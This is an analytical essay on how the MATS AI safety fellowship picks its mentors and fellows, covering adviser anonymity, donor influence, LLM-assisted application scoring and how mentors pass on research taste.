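An agenda that MATS rejects may still get fellows through another programme. Kidd estimates that at least 100, and perhaps 150, of the mentors MATS turned away were good enough to mentor, and he has been passing such names to other programmes for two or three years. Those programmes get a ready-made list of mentors, along with MATS's opinion of who is good, when they might otherwise have formed their own.

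### The dispute over anonymous advisers

At first, MATS published only statistics about its advisers, such as how many worked in each field. A commenter on MATS's account of the process objected that this was too little information for anyone to check the chain of trust, since readers could infer almost nothing about an adviser's judgement from a past job at an AI company or an interest in control. The commenter wanted MATS to name its advisers, which would also let the public hold them accountable.

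MATS replied that it had promised not to identify advisers without their consent. It compared the system to anonymous peer review, in which reviewers can be frank because they needn't fear reprisals, and everyone relies on the editors to keep the process honest. It thought a list of names without ratings might be enough to earn the public's trust, and said it would discuss this with the advisers.

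The commenter suggested letting each adviser choose whether to be named. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which makes grants in the same field, gives this choice to the people who recommend its grants. Only a minority agree to be named, but the commenter thought even a few names helped. The commenter also disputed the comparison with journals, because anonymous review is fairly recent and editors relied on named referees for most of the history of science.

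The comparison with journal reviewers is also imperfect because a reviewer judges one finished paper, whereas a MATS adviser helps decide whether a line of work gets new recruits. More is at stake, so frankness is more valuable, but outsiders also have a better reason to want to know who the advisers are.

MATS later named ten of the twelve advisers, and the other two asked to stay anonymous. The ten included Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, Ethan Perez of Anthropic, Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research and Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research. MATS also named five people who joined the panel for summer 2025, including Ben Garfinkel of GovAI, and Jesse Clifton and Caspar Oesterheld, who study cooperation between AI systems.

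The names support the commenter's argument, because they show things that the statistics didn't. Nanda, Clifton, Oesterheld and another adviser, Lee Sharkey, had all been MATS mentors in winter 2023–24, and Hobbhahn had been a fellow in early 2023. People MATS had already chosen were helping to choose the next mentors, which is one way a programme can keep favouring the same kinds of research. The names also show that the panel became broader, since only two of the first twelve advisers worked on cooperative AI and MATS then added two more.

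MATS says it ignored advisers' ratings of themselves, which implies that some advisers were applying to be mentors. Those advisers were competing for a limited number of places with the people they rated. The rules on conflicts of interest deal with the obvious cases, but they can't do much about an adviser who thinks that work like their own is the most important.

MATS has kept the individual scores private, so advisers can mostly be frank, but this protects them less in small fields. When only one adviser works on agent foundations, a rejected applicant from that field can probably guess who gave the low score.

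### Do mentors determine what fellows are interested in?

Another argument took place in the comments on MATS's report on the winter 2023–24 cohort. A survey for a careers fair had found that the fellows were most interested in Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Akash, a commenter who works in AI policy, found this striking. He suspected that most of the fellows would do more good elsewhere, for example at a government AI safety institute or in a new organization, and asked whether the survey reflected something about MATS's culture.

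Kidd thought the fellows' research explained it. About 44% of them worked on interpretability and another 17% on oversight or control, areas where AI companies had world-leading teams. Nanda, who had ten fellows that winter, similarly argued that someone who has spent a few months on interpretability and wants to continue will naturally look at Anthropic, which had an excellent team.

Akash answered that this left open where the fellows' interests came from. People might have chosen interpretability because they wanted to work at those companies. MATS had also shaped the cohort's interests by choosing the mentors and selecting the fellows. Another fellowship, ERA, was giving two-thirds of its places to governance and technical governance. Akash thought MATS could have come much closer to a cohort like that if it had wanted one.

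Kidd replied that MATS had tried to recruit governance mentors and mostly failed. It supported two, Richard Ngo and Daniel Kokotajlo, in winter 2022–23, but neither took on fellows after the training phase. In summer 2023 it approached seven people, and only one was interested. Before the summer 2024 cohort, which had four governance mentors, it approached 25 people and heard from seven more who were interested. Kidd thought that other fellowships were already using most of the available people, and that some policy researchers might not want to be associated with the alignment community in Berkeley. MATS was considering a larger shift, but the supply of mentors limited it.

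This was a good explanation for early 2024, but it was incomplete by winter 2024–25. Fifteen researchers in governance and strategy applied to be mentors for that cohort. MATS accepted six of them and gave them eight of its 77 fellows. The nine it turned away may have been weak candidates, but by then the advisers and staff were limiting the number of governance mentors at least as much as any shortage was.

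Akash's argument has limits too. When MATS looked at the research interests of 1,331 applicants in 2024, interpretability was the most popular area, so many people wanted to do it before any mentor had picked them. But people decide whether to apply partly based on the list of mentors. Someone who wanted to study arms control might have seen a page of interpretability researchers and applied to GovAI instead, so the applicants' interests don't show who would have applied if the list had been different.

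### What donors influence

Donors can affect the choice of mentors without seeing an application. The largest donor in this field is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. Its team that funds training and recruitment gave more than $150 million in 2025, and the team's biggest grantees included MATS and Constellation, which runs the Astra fellowship. MATS says that in 2024 it also received money from the Foresight Institute, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the Long-Term Future Fund and several individuals. After the winter 2023–24 cohort, MATS said it could not have run the programme without Open Philanthropy and a group of smaller donors.

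MATS acknowledged at the time that the number of fellows it could support depended on its funding, which depended partly on donors' enthusiasm for that cohort's mentors. This gave MATS a clear incentive to choose mentors whom donors liked.

Kidd told Haimes that MATS responded to this incentive by trying from the beginning to understand how Open Philanthropy made its funding decisions, so that it could copy the method and improve on it. To do this, he assembled a panel of the experts whom the funder consulted or would consult. Open Philanthropy liked the system and gave MATS more money over time. Kidd thinks this is one of the main reasons MATS survived when many projects that started in 2022 did not.

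Haimes said this sounded like a warning sign, since MATS seemed to be choosing mentors according to what would get it funded. Kidd disagreed. He said that Open Philanthropy's staff discussed with MATS early on which kinds of research they wanted to support, but that MATS has not consulted them about mentors for at least two and a half years. He described MATS as more like a regranter, an organization that a donor trusts to give out money on its behalf. He added that other donors have been choosier. Longview Philanthropy and the Navigation Fund, for instance, want to fill gaps that Coefficient Giving has left.

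There is no reason to doubt that Coefficient Giving stays out of individual decisions, but it has little need to take part if the panel consists of people it would have asked anyway. Kidd could fairly reply that these people are the best-known experts in the field and that any serious funder would consult them. In that case, the funder and MATS agree because both listen to the same people. The result for an unpopular agenda is much the same, since a researcher who fails to get a grant then meets similar judges at MATS.

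MATS's comparison with peer review also complicates Kidd's account. In that exchange, MATS said the integrity of the process depended on its "editors", meaning its own team and its main funders. A journal's editors have the last word on what gets published, so the comparison suggests that funders share in the final decision. Perhaps MATS meant only that funders can stop paying if they lose confidence in the process, as any charity's funders can, but that power is considerable when one funder is so large.

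Kidd also told Haimes that it is very hard to find anything worth funding that Coefficient Giving has not already funded. That may be because Coefficient Giving has covered the field well, but Kidd's idea of what is worth funding comes from much the same circle of experts, so he would probably think this even if they had missed something important. A list of the agendas that MATS has supported after Coefficient Giving turned them down would be a better test. If several of the long shots Kidd describes are on that list, his claim to independence is strong.

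Donors also influence who is able to mentor. Open Philanthropy lists a grant of $1,557,000 to Timaeus for operating expenses. Jesse Hoogland, who leads Timaeus, was a MATS mentor in winter 2023–24. A researcher with a salary and a team can offer fellows a project and somewhere to continue it, but one whose grant is about to run out may never apply to mentor, so the advisers would not rate them.

### Company fellowships

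An AI company that runs its own fellowship usually pays the fellows, supplies their mentors and may later offer them jobs. The agendas on offer are mostly ones the company's staff already work on. In 2025, Anthropic Fellows and MATS were probably the two main ways that Anthropic found people for its safety teams, so it has good reason to train fellows in the kind of research it needs.

Anthropic uses some outside mentors. One of the scheme's best-known papers is about *subliminal learning*, in which a model picks up a trait, such as a preference for owls, by training on lists of numbers generated by another model with that trait. Sam Marks of Anthropic and Owain Evans, who works elsewhere, jointly supervised it. Evans has also mentored at MATS, so a fellow could have come across the same agenda through either scheme. An outside mentor widens the choice of agendas only if the company invites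 someone whose interests differ from those of its staff.

One critic complained that two of the six papers from a round of Anthropic Fellows were not about safety. The first paper showed that reasoning models sometimes do worse on a problem when they reason for longer. The second described a way to train models without labelled examples, which the critic thought would mainly make them more capable. A defender of the programme replied that research often departs from its plan, and that it was acceptable for one paper in six to be off topic and another to serve both safety and capabilities.

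Nanda said he knew many of the people involved and was confident that they sincerely cared about safety, even if they were mistaken. Another participant answered that when an employer stands to gain billions of dollars, even sincere people can talk themselves into almost anything without noticing. Nobody can settle that by reading the papers. Either way, fellows are in a weak position to object, because a newcomer who hopes for a job at the company has little reason to tell a mentor there that the project has nothing to do with safety.

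Fellows can also work with Anthropic or OpenAI staff through MATS, where a panel from several organizations has rated the mentors first. The panel is not entirely independent of the companies, since Perez and Nanda sat on it, but it also included people from non-profits and policy institutes, who have less reason to share the companies' preferences. This matters most for agendas that go against a company's interests. A researcher who studies how governments could force AI companies to stop training new models is unlikely to become a mentor in one of those companies' fellowships, but could apply to MATS, where someone on the panel might think the work is important.

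## Who is admitted, and what do they already believe?

MATS accepts people from many backgrounds but is stricter about their aims. MATS (2026) says it welcomes applicants whom traditional pipelines may overlook, and that a background in machine learning helps but isn't essential. According to MATS's *Summer 2026*, applicants to that cohort didn't need any experience in AI safety. But MATS also tells applicants that it wants people "genuinely committed to alignment, security, and responsible governance", and that they should already know the main accounts of how AI could cause a catastrophe. Its ideal applicant for summer 2026 knew the field as well as someone who had finished a course from BlueDot Impact, which teaches AI safety to newcomers. A fellow who fit this description would share the field's aims and know its main ideas before meeting a mentor.

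The most detailed evidence about who gets in comes from an unsigned analysis of MATS data, generated on 10 May 2026, with 31 short write-ups about the summer 2026 admissions round and the four before it. The author probably works for MATS or closely with it, because one write-up, MATS's *B4 — Do references (and their type) predict ranking?*, credits some of the data labelling to "Sanyu", and MATS's *Sanyu Rajakumar* says that Rajakumar runs the application process. MATS's public pages confirm the outline (120 fellows, 100 mentors, several stages of admissions and an acceptance rate of about 4–7%) but not the more detailed figures. The analysis also contains mistakes, and its tables are safer to rely on than its text. For example, the text says that streams working on AI control weigh mathematical skill strongly against applicants, but the table shows a small weight in their favour.

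### The summer 2026 process

Applicants to MATS first described their background and motivation and chose the tracks that interested them. A language model removed applicants who clearly fell below a minimum standard. Language models then scored the remaining applications against written rubrics, and these scores largely decided who could apply to streams. The streams ran their own tests and interviews and sent MATS ranked lists of applicants. MATS made offers to the people near the top and put the others on a waiting list. Applicants could not use a language model to write any part of the application unless a form or test explicitly allowed it.

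The numbers at each stage come from MATS's *B1 — How many applicants made it to each stage?*

| Stage | Applicants | Share of all applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Applied | 2,203 | 100% |
| Passed the first screen | 1,991 | 90.4% |
| Reached the streams | 804 | 36.5% |
| At least one stream showed interest | 519 | 23.6% |
| At least one stream ranked them | 189 | 8.6% |
| Received an offer | 126 | 5.7% |

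The overview of the analysis gives a lower figure for those who reached the streams, about 600, which may cover only the empirical track, where 638 did. Offers went to 6.4% of the people who chose the empirical track and 3.8% of those who chose policy and strategy, though many chose more than one.

The language model also advised each stream on whether to take an applicant further, and its advice was lenient. MATS's *A7 — How well did the LLM's stream recommendations match actual rankings?* covers 9,143 pairings of an applicant with a stream. The model recommended going further in 8,340 of them, but the stream ranked the applicant in only 3% of those. Streams ranked the applicant in 257 pairings overall, and the model had advised against going further in six of those. The author concludes that the model's rejections are highly accurate. But the streams saw the advice, which may have influenced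 them, and they never saw the 212 people who failed the first screen, so nobody knows how many of those a mentor would have wanted.

### How the scoring works

For the empirical track, MATS combined three marks into one score:

score = 0.50 × research skills × relevance + 0.35 × technical skills + 0.15 × soft skills

Machine learning engineering made up half of the technical mark, software engineering 30% and mathematics 20%. The relevance multiplier depended on how well an applicant's experience matched the streams they wanted to join. It was 1.0 for direct experience, 0.85 for adjacent experience and 0.60 for distant experience. The final score ran from 0 to 4, according to MATS's *A1 — Does the composite score predict stream rankings?*

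Suppose an applicant gets 3 out of 4 for research skills, 2 for machine learning engineering, 4 for software engineering, 3 for mathematics and 3 for soft skills. The technical mark is 0.50 × 2 + 0.30 × 4 + 0.20 × 3, or 2.8. If the applicant's experience is directly relevant, the score is:

0.50 × 3 × 1.0 + 0.35 × 2.8 + 0.15 × 3 = 2.93

The same person would get about 2.71 with adjacent experience and 2.33 with distant experience. Empirical applicants who reached the streams averaged 2.46, according to MATS's *A4 — Did the special-advance pathways add value?*, so relevance alone can move this applicant from well above that average to below it. Full marks for everything except research would raise the score with distant experience only to 2.90, which isn't enough to make up the difference.

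The multiplier depends on experience rather than belief. Still, someone who has done directly relevant research has probably read many of the same papers as the mentor and may know some of the same people.

MATS chose these weights by judgement. MATS's *A3 — Are the composite weights right?* later tried other values for the multipliers, and none predicted the streams' choices noticeably better. It concludes that the existing values were essentially optimal, but the result could equally mean that their exact size hardly matters. The trial never raised the multiplier for distant experience above 0.70, so it doesn't show what would happen without a penalty. It also treated the streams' choices as the right answer. If mentors prefer people like themselves, a formula that predicts their choices well will reproduce that preference.

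Some applicants reached the streams without the required score. Neel Nanda selects fellows through a separate process, and MATS counted 23 of his trainees among the summer 2026 applicants. Fourteen of them scored below the central cutoff, but eight of those were still on a ranked list, perhaps Nanda's own. They had presumably already learned some of his approach, so a survey on the first day of the fellowship would miss part of his influence. Another 118 people advanced because the language model had recommended them for particular streams, and streams ranked 13 of them.

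MATS also tested research taste before admission. Many empirical streams asked applicants to assess an imaginary research direction, and 393 did so. *A5 — Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?* reports that streams ranked 47% of those with the top grade and 12% of those with the bottom grade. Test results were almost unrelated to the main score, so the test seems to have measured something else. Whoever wrote the marking scheme had to decide what good taste was, and fellows who later show that kind of taste may already have had it when they applied.

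Interpretability streams put the most weight on mathematics and research skills, while control streams favoured software engineering and soft skills, according to MATS's *A6 — Per-stream-cluster attribute profiles*. These patterns rest on 41 and 59 ranked applicants, so the exact weights are uncertain. But if a mentor and a fellow are both good at mathematics, the most likely explanation is that the mentor selected for that skill.

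### Agreement about AI risks

The closest thing to a measure of applicants' beliefs is a question that asked them to put AI risks in order. MATS gave each answer a score from 0 to 100 for how closely it matched a reference ordering. This was one of three ways it tried to tell whether people were working on AI safety for the right reasons, according to MATS's *B3 — Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?* The author divided the applicants into fifths by score:

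| Fifth of applicants | Average score | Share ranked by a stream |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 40.5 | 3.8% |
| Second | 57.9 | 5.3% |
| Middle | 69.7 | 8.4% |
| Fourth | 81.2 | 10.5% |
| Highest | 94.8 | 15.1% |

Applicants in the highest fifth were four times as likely as those in the lowest to get onto a stream's list. By a rough calculation from the table, all applicants averaged about 69, while those on a stream's list averaged about 77. Selection therefore moved the group about 8 points closer to the reference ordering before the fellowship began. That shift is modest, and about 40 of the people listed came from the lowest two-fifths.

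The author measures the relationship with the *AUC*, or "area under the curve", which came to 0.646. This means that a randomly chosen applicant whom a stream ranked would have a higher score than a randomly chosen applicant whom no stream ranked about 65% of the time, counting ties as half. A score with no predictive value would get 50%, and a perfect one 100%. The margin of error runs from 0.607 to 0.688, so the relationship is very unlikely to be due to chance, but it is too weak to predict what will happen to any one applicant.

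Among empirical applicants who reached the streams, the AUC falls to 0.612. Some weakening is normal after a cut, which removes many of the low scorers and leaves a more similar group. The scoring formula gave the risk ranking no weight, so people with low agreement must have been cut for other reasons. Perhaps they had less relevant research experience, or lost points in the first screen for what they wrote about their motivation.

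The figures don't support the author's conclusion that most of the link comes from these earlier stages. Among those who reached the streams, the score keeps about three-quarters of its advantage over chance. The two margins of error overlap, and the second figure leaves out the other tracks.

Agreement with the reference ordering might still matter little to the streams. MATS's *A2 — Do additional Stage-2 signals add value over the composite?* reports that adding the risk ranking to the main score raised the AUC from 0.678 to 0.705, but the margin of error for that improvement includes zero. A mentor choosing between two applicants with similar skills may barely notice who is closer to the reference ordering.

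Experience in the field was a weaker predictor. MATS counted the kinds of AI safety involvement each applicant listed, such as courses and research programmes. This count had an AUC of only 0.525, possibly because it gave a short course as much weight as a serious research placement. The length of an applicant's involvement had a higher AUC, 0.597, among the 1,235 people who gave a usable answer.

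### Referees and repeat applicants

Applicants could name up to two referees. MATS reports that streams ranked 19.6% of the 250 applicants with a referee from an AI safety organization, but only 7.2% of the rest. This slightly overstates the gap, because the rest include 412 people with no referee on record, many of whom probably dropped out before MATS collected references. Without them, the 7.2% rises to about 8.9%, which is still less than half of 19.6%.

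The simplest explanation is that people with such referees have already done AI safety research, and the formula rewards relevant experience. But the streams' reviewers could also read the references, and praise from someone a mentor knows may count for more than praise from a stranger. The referees may also have told applicants what a particular mentor looks for.

Data from the previous cohort offer a little support for the first explanation. MATS's *D3 — Do referee types predict mentor evaluations?* found that mentors later gave slightly higher ratings to fellows with AI safety referees, but that referee type did not improve the prediction once reviewers' scores from admission were included. The comparison covered only 59 fellows, so it could easily have missed a small effect. Connections in the field help, but 140 of the 189 people whom streams ranked in summer 2026 had no referee from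 an AI safety organization.

Returning applicants did much better than first-time applicants: streams ranked 15.2% of them, compared with 6.2% of first-timers, according to MATS's *B8 — Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* Returning applicants made up about a quarter of all applicants and nearly half of those ranked. Some had probably come close the first time, and those with little chance may have given up. Others may have followed MATS's advice between attempts, which includes joining another research programme, publishing blog posts and getting to know the alignment community. If so, a rejection from MATS can draw someone further into the field. Comparing fellows with near misses would then underestimate MATS's influence, because the near misses would have been changing too.

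Applicants choose as well. Of the 108 people who had accepted offers, 40 joined their first-choice stream and 66 joined one of their top three, according to MATS's *B2 — Stream–applicant matching*. Many fellows therefore begin with a mentor whose work they already preferred to most others.

### Acceptance rates

MATS accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022, its first round of open applications. By summer 2025 it accepted 4.3% of those who entered the first stage, or about 7% of those who completed every stage. In summer 2026 it made offers to 5.7% of applicants. Whether this was a rise or a fall depends on which 2025 figure one uses. MATS had also shortened the application, according to MATS, so more of the people who started it may have finished. The number of completed applications went from 878 in winter 2024–25 to 2,210 in summer 2026, according to MATS's *C7 — How has the applicant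 pool changed across cohorts?*

A programme that accepts one applicant in twenty can select for skills, experience and views all at once, which is much harder for a programme that accepts one in three.

### Do applicants believe their answers?

The risk-ranking score shows a selection effect on what applicants wrote, which may differ from what they believed. An engineer who has just finished an introductory course could score 95 by reproducing the expected order while privately thinking the danger is exaggerated, and a biologist with years of pandemic work could sincerely rank engineered pathogens first and score 50. Both scores would reflect how well the applicant knew the field's usual answer. MATS still has some reason to use the question, since it wants fellows who know the field.

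The score is also a poor measure of how closely a fellow agrees with any particular mentor. MATS used one reference ordering, though its mentors disagree about which risks matter most, so a fellow could match the ordering perfectly and still disagree with their own mentor. MATS could easily check this by asking its mentors the same question.

Some critics think MATS gives too little weight to applicants' beliefs. One claimed that half of the fellows couldn't explain why AI might threaten humanity's survival. MATS disagreed, but acknowledged that more and more of its mentors care mainly about whether fellows can carry out research, and less about their knowledge of strategy. This fits the finding that the risk ranking adds little once skills are known. An informal poll of the summer 2025 cohort found that a significant minority had pre-ordered Eliezer Yudkowsky's new book about the danger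 from AI, which shows interest but not necessarily agreement.

MATS has considered selecting more strongly for commitment. According to MATS, a memo by Chris Ackerman argues for this, and the analysis recommends keeping the risk-ranking question as an easy and effective screen. The concern is that someone who mainly wants a career in AI could take the training and then work on making models more capable. One mentor, however, argues that concern about extinction is a poor test for technical researchers, and would rather have people who badly want to understand how intelligence works. A stricter test would also turn away people with unusual views about the risks, who might be most likely to notice a mistake in the usual ranking.

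No one measured the same people's views after the fellowship, so the data can't show whether fellows moved closer to their mentors' views or further away. A survey before and after the fellowship could ask people how they would order the risks and how they think MATS's staff would. The first answer would show whether they share the field's view, and the second how well they know it. If fellows predicted the staff's ordering equally well both times, but their own orderings moved towards it, then their beliefs had changed and not just their knowledge.

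## What do mentors pass on during a fellowship?

A fellow who already shares some of the field's views has ten to twelve weeks to pick up a mentor's views. A mentor can pass on technique (how to run an experiment or construct a proof), research taste and a way of framing problems. Fellows can also pick these up from other mentors, MATS staff and dozens of other fellows. The mentor's influence starts with the projects on offer.

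### The list of projects

A project on a mentor's list comes with the mentor's framing of the problem. Neel Nanda explains his in the description of his summer 2026 stream, published by MATS. He starts from where he wants the field to be when AI reaches human level, asks what stands in the way, and picks the problems that people can study on today's models. Fellows can use a wide range of methods, such as examining a model's internal workings or reading its written reasoning and changing parts of it to see what happens, but they follow Nanda's way of choosing problems.

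Nanda teaches this approach before he makes his final selection. In winter 2023–24 he trained 30 people remotely for about a month. They watched him do research live, read the main papers on mechanistic interpretability together, and discussed whether the field was useful. They then worked in pairs on a two-week research sprint, and ten continued their sprint projects in Berkeley. The live sessions let trainees watch an expert work at length, which Lave and Wenger's apprentice butchers never got to do. Nanda reports in *Neel Nanda MATS Applications Open Due Aug 29* that the typical participant rates the training as 1.5 to 2.5 times as valuable as what they would otherwise have done.

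Other streams vary in how much choice they give fellows. The table shows how five of the summer 2026 streams assigned projects, ordered from least choice to most.

| Stream | How fellows get a project |
|---|---|
| Cybersecurity benchmarks | The mentors assign the direction and fellows choose the tactics |
| Alignment Research Center (ARC) | Mentor and fellow agree on a project that serves ARC's goals |
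| AI control | The mentor proposes several projects, and fellows can pitch their own |
| Agent foundations (Abram Demski) | Mentor and fellow settle on a topic by about the second week |
| Megastream | Fellows hear dozens of pitches, can add their own, and try some for a week |

The Megastream is a coalition of mentors who share one application. Its projects range from AI control to model welfare, so a fellow can choose between several ways of framing the problem. That choice narrows from the second week, when whoever pitched the project becomes its primary mentor and has the main say on its key milestones.

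ARC, a small research group in Berkeley, wants fellows who are excited about developing a mathematical account of why neural networks behave as they do. Its fellows have less choice of problem but far more contact with researchers. They work in ARC's offices and typically spend about a quarter of their time collaborating with other researchers or learning about their work, which is closer to the Liberian tailors' apprenticeship than an hour a week on a video call is.

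Arthur Conmy's stream tests whether interpretability techniques help with real safety problems. He says he finds it easier to steer a project than to teach someone from scratch how to work fast, so he looks for people who already have much of the technique and supplies much of the research taste himself.

In a survey of the summer 2023 cohort, about a quarter of fellows said they had total creative control over their research direction. Another quarter had chosen one from a list or been assigned one, and the rest were in between. The following winter, the most common arrangement was for the mentor to "shape" the fellow's choice. Even fellows with total control had applied to a particular mentor, usually because of the mentor's subject.

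After the winter 2023–24 MATS programme, many fewer mentors said it had advanced their own research agenda than had expected it to. MATS thought first-time mentors had expected too much from ten weeks.

### Weekly meetings

When SERI advertised the winter 2022 cohort, it said mentors would meet fellows for one or two hours a week "to share their research agenda" and supervise their work. Contact was still near that level in winter 2023–24, when the median fellow reported two hours of communication with a mentor each week and the average was three.

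About half of the summer 2023 fellows said their mentor discussed only the broad outline of the project, while the other half had mentors who went into the details of carrying it out. Fellows mostly pick up research taste from broad discussion, and they can also learn technique when the mentor goes into detail.

Boyd Kane's *MATS 9 Retrospective and Advice* shows how mentors can pass on research taste by correcting fellows. Kane called the Thursday meeting the place "where experiments went to die", and sometimes learned there that a whole day's work had been doomed from the start. The mentors also kept pressing for more speed and ambition. Kane found this very educational, but warned that the right attitude is easy to learn badly. A fellow whose idea is rejected may learn only that the mentor dislikes ideas of that kind, and not why the idea was bad.

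One summer 2023 fellow credited 70% of the programme's value to a mentor who explained how he thought about research, and said the work would have been far less promising without the mentor's taste. Other fellows got much less from their mentors. A remote fellow in winter 2023–24 had meetings of 20 to 30 minutes in the last few weeks and used them mainly to report progress. Another fellow's mentor knew the project only in outline, and the fellow thought this was great for intellectual freedom but didn't provide enough help.

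### The research plan

Fellows have to put a problem framing in writing in their research plans. Each plan sets out a *threat model* (an account of how AI could cause harm), a theory of change, and a project that follows from them. In winter 2023–24, former fellows marked the plans out of 100, with 20 points for the threat model and 40 each for the theory of change and the planned work. The median scores were 15, 32 and 32.

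Fellows write the plan halfway through the programme, when most have been working on their project for weeks. They are meant to start with a danger and reason towards a project, but many will have received the project first and must now find the danger it addresses. A fellow could do this well by repeating the mentor's argument, so the marks show that most fellows could make a reasonable case for their work, but not whether they had questioned it.

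Fellows also had a practical reason to make the case persuasive. MATS sometimes used the marks to decide who got an extension, and many fellows reused parts of the plan in applications to the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants for AI safety work. One of the fund's grantmakers ran a workshop for them. At the start of that winter's programme, 69% of fellows felt unconfident about writing a grant proposal, and by the end 82% felt confident. They had learned what a funder wants to hear about risk, which may differ from what they believed.

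In summer 2023, a few mentors told fellows to put their research ahead of the plan, and some fellows neglected it because they already had funding or didn't want an extension. Fellows that summer lost the most marks on the threat model and theory of change. One former fellow later complained to MATS that the proposal and a short talk had taken quite a lot of time away from research.

### Seminars and strategy discussions

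Seminars show fellows how people other than their mentor frame problems. There were 23 in summer 2023 and 12 the following winter, with speakers including Evan Hubinger, Owain Evans and Buck Shlegeris. Fellows in the winter cohort rated them 6.8 out of 10 on average, where 10 meant that a seminar had significantly changed their research interests or priorities. This is a good question about influence, but the average doesn't show how many fellows changed direction, and answering was optional.

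MATS has also tried to teach problem framing as a subject. In winter 2023–24 it ran seven weekly discussions on questions such as how hard alignment is, what AI companies are doing and which government measures would reduce the risk. The median fellow went to four. Just over half wanted fewer discussions, and another 6% wanted many fewer. One fellow found it harder to spare the half-day for reading and discussion as deadlines approached. MATS decided to make the discussions opt-in.

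The introductory course in summer 2023 had fared no better. About a quarter of fellows attended none of its four sessions, and only about 15% attended all of them. Some mentors had told their fellows to give it low priority. Fellows are under pressure to finish a project, and general questions about AI risk are easy to postpone.

### Research managers and other fellows

The research manager's job grew out of a trial with Ethan Perez's fellows in autumn 2023. Each week, a MATS staff member asked every fellow how their project was going, what was holding it up, how much compute it needed and whether they had feedback for Perez. The staff member then summarized the answers for Perez, who said the summaries provided almost all of the value of his individual check-ins.

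Managers mostly help with running a project, such as setting goals and meeting deadlines. They can also raise larger questions, and one fellow said a manager had encouraged the group to think about its theory of change. But judging whether an experiment is worth running takes research experience, and 40% of the mentors who worked with a manager suggested that the manager could have more. According to MATS, managers matter more in the extension, when mentors are less involved and fellows are expected to be more independent.

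Other fellows may matter as much as mentors. In MATS's 2024 survey of former fellows, 82% said their peers were a significant or the most valuable part of the programme, and 72% said the same of mentorship. In winter 2023–24, 38% of fellows chose mentorship as the most valuable part, and half of the others chose their peers.

Peers can pass on technique, taste and framing together. One summer 2023 fellow said people talked about their research all day and quickly told each other that an approach would fail or that a project seemed unimportant. The fellow guessed that this tripled how fast they improved their research ideas. Kane avoided two dead ends by learning from other fellows at dinner that other people were already pursuing the same ideas. Marius Hobbhahn said in a testimonial for MATS that the programme let fellows understand one another's work without committing to anything.

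Fellows interviewed about the 2024 extension told MATS that they had learned "safety language and culture" in the main programme. Some of that language must come from mentors, but fellows could also pick it up from each other. A former fellow who valued getting a better picture of the field called that an "osmosis process" and found it hard to credit to specific people.

### The final presentation

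At the end of the fellowship, fellows explain their work to people who might fund, hire or cite them. In winter 2023–24, each MATS fellow gave a ten-minute talk, which the audience marked out of 100: 50 for what the fellow had done, 30 for why they had done it, and 20 for style. The average mark was 86. The audience included other fellows, MATS staff and local safety researchers, so fellows learned from the marks what this community accepts as a good reason for doing research.

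By summer 2025, MATS was inviting only some teams to give talks, based on their research plans. At the winter 2026 symposium, Kane and Jo Jiao spoke about exposing misaligned models by retraining them in a restricted way (MATS, 2026).

A public deadline also affects which projects fellows choose. In the comments on Kidd's *AI safety undervalues founders* (2025), a mentor who had walked around a recent poster session thought a large majority of the projects were fairly shallow. The mentor accepted that deep scientific work is hard to finish in three months, but argued that even when mentors want fellows to spend the time thinking, fellows' careers benefit most from projects that other people can easily assess. Fellows may learn to prefer such projects whatever their mentor tells them.

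### How much fellows say they learned

In winter 2023–24, MATS asked fellows to rate themselves from 1 to 10 at the start and end of the programme. These were the average gains:

| Skill | What a high score meant | Average gain |
|---|---|---|
| Technical depth | World-class skill in the fellow's own area | 1.53 |
| Breadth | Understanding the agendas of the major alignment organizations | 1.93 |
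| Research taste | Being able to lead a research team | 1.35 |
| Theory of change | Basing research on a strong understanding of the risks | 1.25 |

The largest gain was in understanding other people's research agendas. To score 10 for breadth, a fellow had to discuss any major organization's agenda well enough that its own researchers would consider the fellow fluent in it. The gain is good evidence that fellows learn what the field's agendas are, but it doesn't show that they adopt them, since someone could explain an agenda perfectly and still think it misguided.

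The ratings have the usual weaknesses of self-assessment. Fellows couldn't see their first ratings when they gave their second, and a few rated themselves lower at the end, perhaps because they had discovered how much they didn't know. MATS had no comparison group, so any ten weeks of full-time research might have produced some of the gain.

In summer 2023, 61% of fellows said that at least half of the programme's value came from their mentor. Fellows who attributed less of the value to their mentor tended to report more improvement in developing a theory of change. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that fellows learn to explain why their research matters partly from staff and peers. Fellows also have less reason to work out why a project is worth doing when a mentor gives them a good one.

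In a late 2025 survey, former fellows reported how MATS had affected their careers. According to MATS, 32 named research or technical skill, 30 a stronger résumé, 24 professional connections and 21 a mentor's reference. The accompanying text says connections and credentials dominate, but skill ranks first in the table. None of the listed answers mentions new ideas or a change in beliefs, so the survey provides little evidence about either.

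### Can fellows absorb judgement by osmosis?

Roman Leventov's *An open letter to SERI MATS program organisers* (2023) argued that a few months is too short for fellows to pick up scientific judgement from their mentors. Leventov thought independent safety researchers needed to be unusually good at the philosophy of science, which includes judging what counts as evidence and choosing a line of research. The field had no settled theory to guide them, and they couldn't test their ideas as readily as researchers inside AI companies.

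University students are supposed to acquire this judgement by "osmosis" from their supervisors and peers. Leventov doubted that this worked well even over several years, because it depends so much on how good the supervisor is. He expected it to work worse at MATS, where fellows had only months. He therefore wanted MATS to teach the subject directly, but among the previous cohort's seminars he found only a debate about how much to invest in interpretability and a session on technical writing.

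One commenter disagreed about how people acquire judgement, arguing that software engineering lets people run experiments very quickly, which makes it harder to stay wrong. On this view, a fellow learns from results as well as from the mentor, and twelve weeks is enough time for many small corrections. This works best in empirical research, because a fellow working on the theory of agents may go the whole programme without a result that could prove them wrong.

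MATS replied that it already taught judgement, using what it called the "T-model of research". *Breadth* meant surveying the literature, collecting useful tools and noticing gaps. *Depth* meant forming testable hypotheses and carrying the research through. *Originality* meant identifying a threat and working backwards from it to something a researcher could do now. MATS intended fellows to develop all three through mentorship, a curriculum and individual coaching. It had also run workshops on research strategy the previous winter and planned more.

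Leventov was largely satisfied. He said MATS seemed to be doing most of what he had suggested, though outsiders couldn't see it. He also conceded that people who join a team with a clear agenda need less philosophy of science. Elsewhere, MATS called the third part of the model "epistemology" instead of originality, and by winter 2023–24 it was using "taste". MATS clearly wanted to teach judgement but hadn't settled on what it consisted of.

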